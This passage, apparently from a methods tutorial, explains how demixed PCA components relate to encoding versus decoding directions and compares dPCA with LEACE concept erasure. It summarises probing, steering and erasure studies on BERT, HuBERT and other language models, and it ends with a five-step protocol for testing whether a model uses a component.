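The accuracies assume normally distributed noise. dPCA ranks the first unit's factor far above the second's, so a summary that kept only the largest components would omit the more reliable signal. In a milder case, colour accounted for a small share of the variance in the first area of Kleinman and colleagues' network but could be classified with high accuracy.

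The simplest precaution is to inspect at least the first few components of every factor, whatever their overall rank, and to report single-trial accuracy alongside the explained variance. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a useful comparison because it accounts for noise when ranking components.

Rescaling the units also shows how much the ranking depends on a few very active units. Kobak and colleagues took the square root of the firing rates, which reduces the influence of the most active neurons, and got similar results. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation is a stronger correction. It raises the rank of small reliable signals but gives units that contain only noise the same weight as the rest.

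## Does a component show that the network uses the factor?

A component can pass every check described so far without affecting what the network does. The shuffle test shows only that a linear decoder can read the factor from held-out activity. The component may not hold all the linearly readable information about the factor, because other directions can carry copies of it. The network's behaviour may not depend on the factor either, because later stages may not use the activity that carries it. dPCA does not directly test either possibility. To test them, the researcher has to change the activity and observe the effect.

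### Reading a factor and changing it

In the example of the two noiseless units with activities s + c and c, the stimulus decoder is (1, −1) and the encoder is (1, 0). If the network's output is the activity of unit 2, the output depends only on the context, even though the stimulus component recovers the stimulus perfectly.

The table shows four ways of intervening on the stimulus component. In the second and third rows, k is the amount of activity added.

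| Change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 (context readout and output) | Stimulus readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s + c | c | s |
| Add k along the encoder | s + c + k | c | s + k |
| Add k along the decoder | s + c + k | c − k | s + 2k |
| Subtract FDx | c | c | 0 |
| Project out the decoder direction | s/2 + c | s/2 + c | 0 |

Adding activity along the encoder changes only the stimulus readout. The output stays the same, which is correct for a network that doesn't use the stimulus. Adding activity along the decoder also changes unit 2, so the output changes. A researcher who treated (1, −1) as "the stimulus direction" would wrongly conclude that the stimulus controls the output.

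Moving the activity along the decoder can also put the network into a state it never normally enters. With a low stimulus and c = +1, the activity is (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) gives (2, 1), the activity that a high stimulus produces in the same context. Adding (1, −1) changes the stimulus readout by the same amount but gives (1, 0), which doesn't occur in any of the four conditions.

Removing the stimulus raises the same problem. The reconstruction FDx is (s, 0), and subtracting it leaves c in both units. Projecting out the decoder direction instead subtracts the part of the activity that lies along (1, −1). The old decoder then returns zero, but both units still contain s/2, so a new classifier that predicts a high stimulus whenever unit 1 is above 1 is right in three of the four conditions. The output now also depends on the stimulus, which it didn't before.

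### Erasing a factor with LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) show in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) how to hide a labelled concept from linear classifiers while changing the activity as little as possible. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activity is the same for every level of the concept. An eraser therefore has to cancel the differences between those averages. In the two-unit example, the difference between the stimulus averages lies along the encoder, (1, 0).

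Setting unit 1 to zero would achieve this, but it would also discard the context signal in that unit. LEACE finds the map with the smallest mean squared change. For a factor that is +1 or −1 equally often and moves the activity along a single direction a, LEACE subtracts

a aᵀC⁻¹x / ρ, where ρ = aᵀC⁻¹a

Here C is the covariance matrix of the full activity. dPCA's reconstruction is FDx = a aᵀC⁻¹x, so the two maps differ only by the factor ρ, the share of the label's variance that the best linear readout can predict. Without noise, ρ is 1 in the two-unit example, and the maps coincide. Both subtract the difference between the units (unit 1 minus unit 2) from unit 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged.

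With a noise variance of 1 in each unit, ρ falls to 0.4:

| Map | Subtracted from unit 1 | Left in unit 1, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
| dPCA | 0.4 × unit 1 − 0.2 × unit 2 | 0.6s + 0.8c |
| LEACE | unit 1 − 0.5 × unit 2 | 0.5c |

dPCA shrinks its reconstruction to limit the error from noise, so subtracting it removes only 40% of the stimulus effect. The remedy is to replace FD with

F(DF)⁻¹D

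which undoes the shrinkage. If the researcher keeps all of a factor's components at one moment, with balanced data and no ridge penalty, this is exactly LEACE's map. It works for factors with more than two levels as well.

LEACE has its own drawback here, since it halves the context signal in unit 1. Subtracting the plain difference between the units would keep that signal but raise the mean squared change from 2.5 to 3. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the activity and a second label. If the second label is the context, SPLINCE gives the same result as subtracting the plain difference.

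A linear readout can sometimes tell two stimuli apart even when their average activity is equal. Suppose stimulus A produces the values 1, 1 and −2 equally often, while B produces −1, −1 and 2. Both average zero, yet guessing A for positive values and B for negative ones is right two-thirds of the time. The proof doesn't apply here because it covers convex losses, such as squared error, and the number of mistakes isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about measures based on ranking.

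### Does the component hold all the information?

If two units carry identical copies of a signal, a decoder can read it perfectly from either one. Removing one copy then leaves the other. To measure this, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, divide the activity into a subspace assigned to a concept and whatever remains after its removal. They train linear classifiers on each and report four measures:

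- **Retention** is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy for the concept outside it.
- **Purity** is the error rate for another concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference** is the error rate for that other concept outside it.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. The researchers tested five ways of finding one, but did not test dPCA. The five were logistic regression, LDA, PCA on the class averages, the covariance between activity and labels, and LEACE.

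Their first experiment used short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions, and BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. They used separate data to find the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. The table gives the results for the gender subspace in percent, with profession as the other concept.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
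|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

All four methods find a direction that identifies gender almost perfectly. But after the researchers removed the direction found by logistic regression, a new classifier still reached 98.7% accuracy. Gender can be read from many directions in BERT, so high accuracy alone can't show that a direction is the only one, or the one the model uses.

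For a two-level factor with a single direction, dPCA's decoder points the same way as LDA's, and its encoder points along the difference between the class averages, as the covariance method does. The results therefore suggest that projecting out the decoder would probably leave most of the gender information readable, as it left the stimulus readable in the two-unit example, and that projecting out the encoder should remove far more.

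Interference between two factors can be asymmetric. Removing LEACE's gender subspace raised the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing its profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace has many more dimensions, so it can overlap more with gender.

The second experiment used HuBERT, a model of recorded speech, and compared 39 speech sounds with the identity of the speaker. For speech sounds, logistic regression had 87.0% retention and 85.6% leakage. LEACE had slightly lower retention, 82.6%, but only 29.6% leakage, which is still well above the 7.8% from always guessing the most common sound.

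Speaker identity was harder to isolate. Naowarat and colleagues used speech from 40 people to find the subspace and tested it on 40 others. Classifiers identified the new speakers with 48.9% accuracy from LEACE's subspace and 54.4% from the activity outside it. When the researchers used the same data to find the subspace and train the classifiers, accuracy outside the subspace fell to the level of guessing. LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to fit it, and the new speakers differed in ways that did not appear in the first 40 speakers' data.

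With more data (1,172 speakers) and a 40-dimensional subspace, leakage fell to 39.7%. Expanding the subspace to 500 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9%, but the error for speech sounds inside the subspace also dropped, from 89.0% to 30.2%, so the subspace no longer contained mainly speaker information. The same difficulty arises with dPCA whenever the levels in the experiment are a small sample of a much larger set, such as topics or people, because its components describe the levels used to fit them.

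### Does changing the activity change the output?

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested the difference between reading a factor and changing it in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from a discriminant that accounts for the spread within each class to the plain difference between the class averages. They didn't use dPCA, but these two ends of the range closely match its decoder and encoder, respectively.

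The researchers used each direction to read a concept (truthfulness or sentiment) from the model's activity, and to steer the model by adding activity along the direction. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was closer to the discriminant than the best direction for steering was. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the average difference. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the average difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for reading and steering matched. The encoder is therefore the better direction to try first when changing a component,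 but it won't always be the most effective.

A component that separates a factor can also control a model's output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran ordinary PCA on the activity of two small language models as they read sentences in two languages, then kept the component that best separated the languages. When activity was added along this component at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, 99.4% of the characters in its replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length.

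This is strong evidence that the axis can change the language. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally chooses a language, because the added activity was five times the average distance between the two languages. Removing the axis is a better test of normal use. With Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the output characters were Chinese before the removal. Removing the axis in the early or middle layers made no difference, but removing it in layer 24, the last layer, reduced that share to 17.6%, and the model tended to switch to English.

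Results from the last layer need caution, because steering there often made the model repeat itself. The reported random controls are for steering, so they don't show what removing a random direction from that layer would do. Removing the axis also failed to suppress the language completely, especially for Spanish. Srivastav suggests that this is because the model stores language redundantly, but the choice of axis could be another reason. In the noiseless two-unit example, projecting out the first PCA axis leaves a signal proportional to −0.53s + 0.32c, which still depends mostly on the stimulus. This example has no redundancy, and the removal fails only because the PCA axis isn't the encoder.

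Not every readable direction gives this much control. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions that identify empathy in a model's activity, but intervening on them shifted automated empathy scores partially at best. The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, performance dropped most at layer 11, although linear classifiers read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

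### Testing a demixed component

Suppose dPCA has found language components in the earlier hypothetical experiment with four topics and three languages. The following tests would show whether the model uses them to choose the language of its replies:

1. **Switch the language.** Take the language part of the average activity for German, subtract the one for English, and add the difference while the model processes an English prompt. This change lies entirely along the language encoders and has a natural size. The reply should switch to German and stay on the same topic. A comparison with the reply to a real German prompt shows how much of the normal effect the change reproduces.

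2. **Erase the language.** Subtract F(DF)⁻¹Dx, then train a new classifier on the changed activity and test it on new sentences. If it still identifies the language, the erasure is incomplete. Later layers may also recover the information from other tokens, so the researcher may have to erase it in several layers. Belrose and colleagues do this one layer at a time, fitting each eraser to the activity that the previous erasures have already changed.

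3. **Compare with other changes of the same size.** Random directions show how much any disturbance affects the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses up to 50 of them, along with an unrelated feature at the same strength. For a dPCA component, another factor's encoder is an obvious addition. Pushing along a topic encoder should change the topic and leave the language alone.

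4. **Measure the damage.** Check that replies are still fluent and that predictions on unrelated text barely change. The choice of eraser matters here. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

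5. **Check that the intervention was strong enough.** If the language doesn't change, the push may simply have been too weak. *Detection != Reliable Control* guards against this by measuring how much the generated text changes overall, with random directions as a baseline.

The researcher should choose the measure of success in advance, because an intervention can affect one behaviour and not another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a steering test that failed its validity check, and draws no causal conclusion from that test. In a second, exploratory test, the intervention often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the model's eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

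If a switch of natural size and a verified erasure both change the language, and the controls don't, the model uses the activity along those encoders, at least in that layer and for that kind of prompt. If the erasure leaves the language unchanged, the model may not use the component, or it may get the same information from a nonlinear code that the eraser can't remove. Repeating the switch for each topic would show whether the effect depends on the topic, which an average over all the prompts could hide.

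Few brain experiments can change a single component in this way, because doing so requires setting the activity of hundreds of neurons individually. For example, the silencing experiment in the maze study weakened the goal signal without significantly changing the rats' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether their choices depend on that signal.
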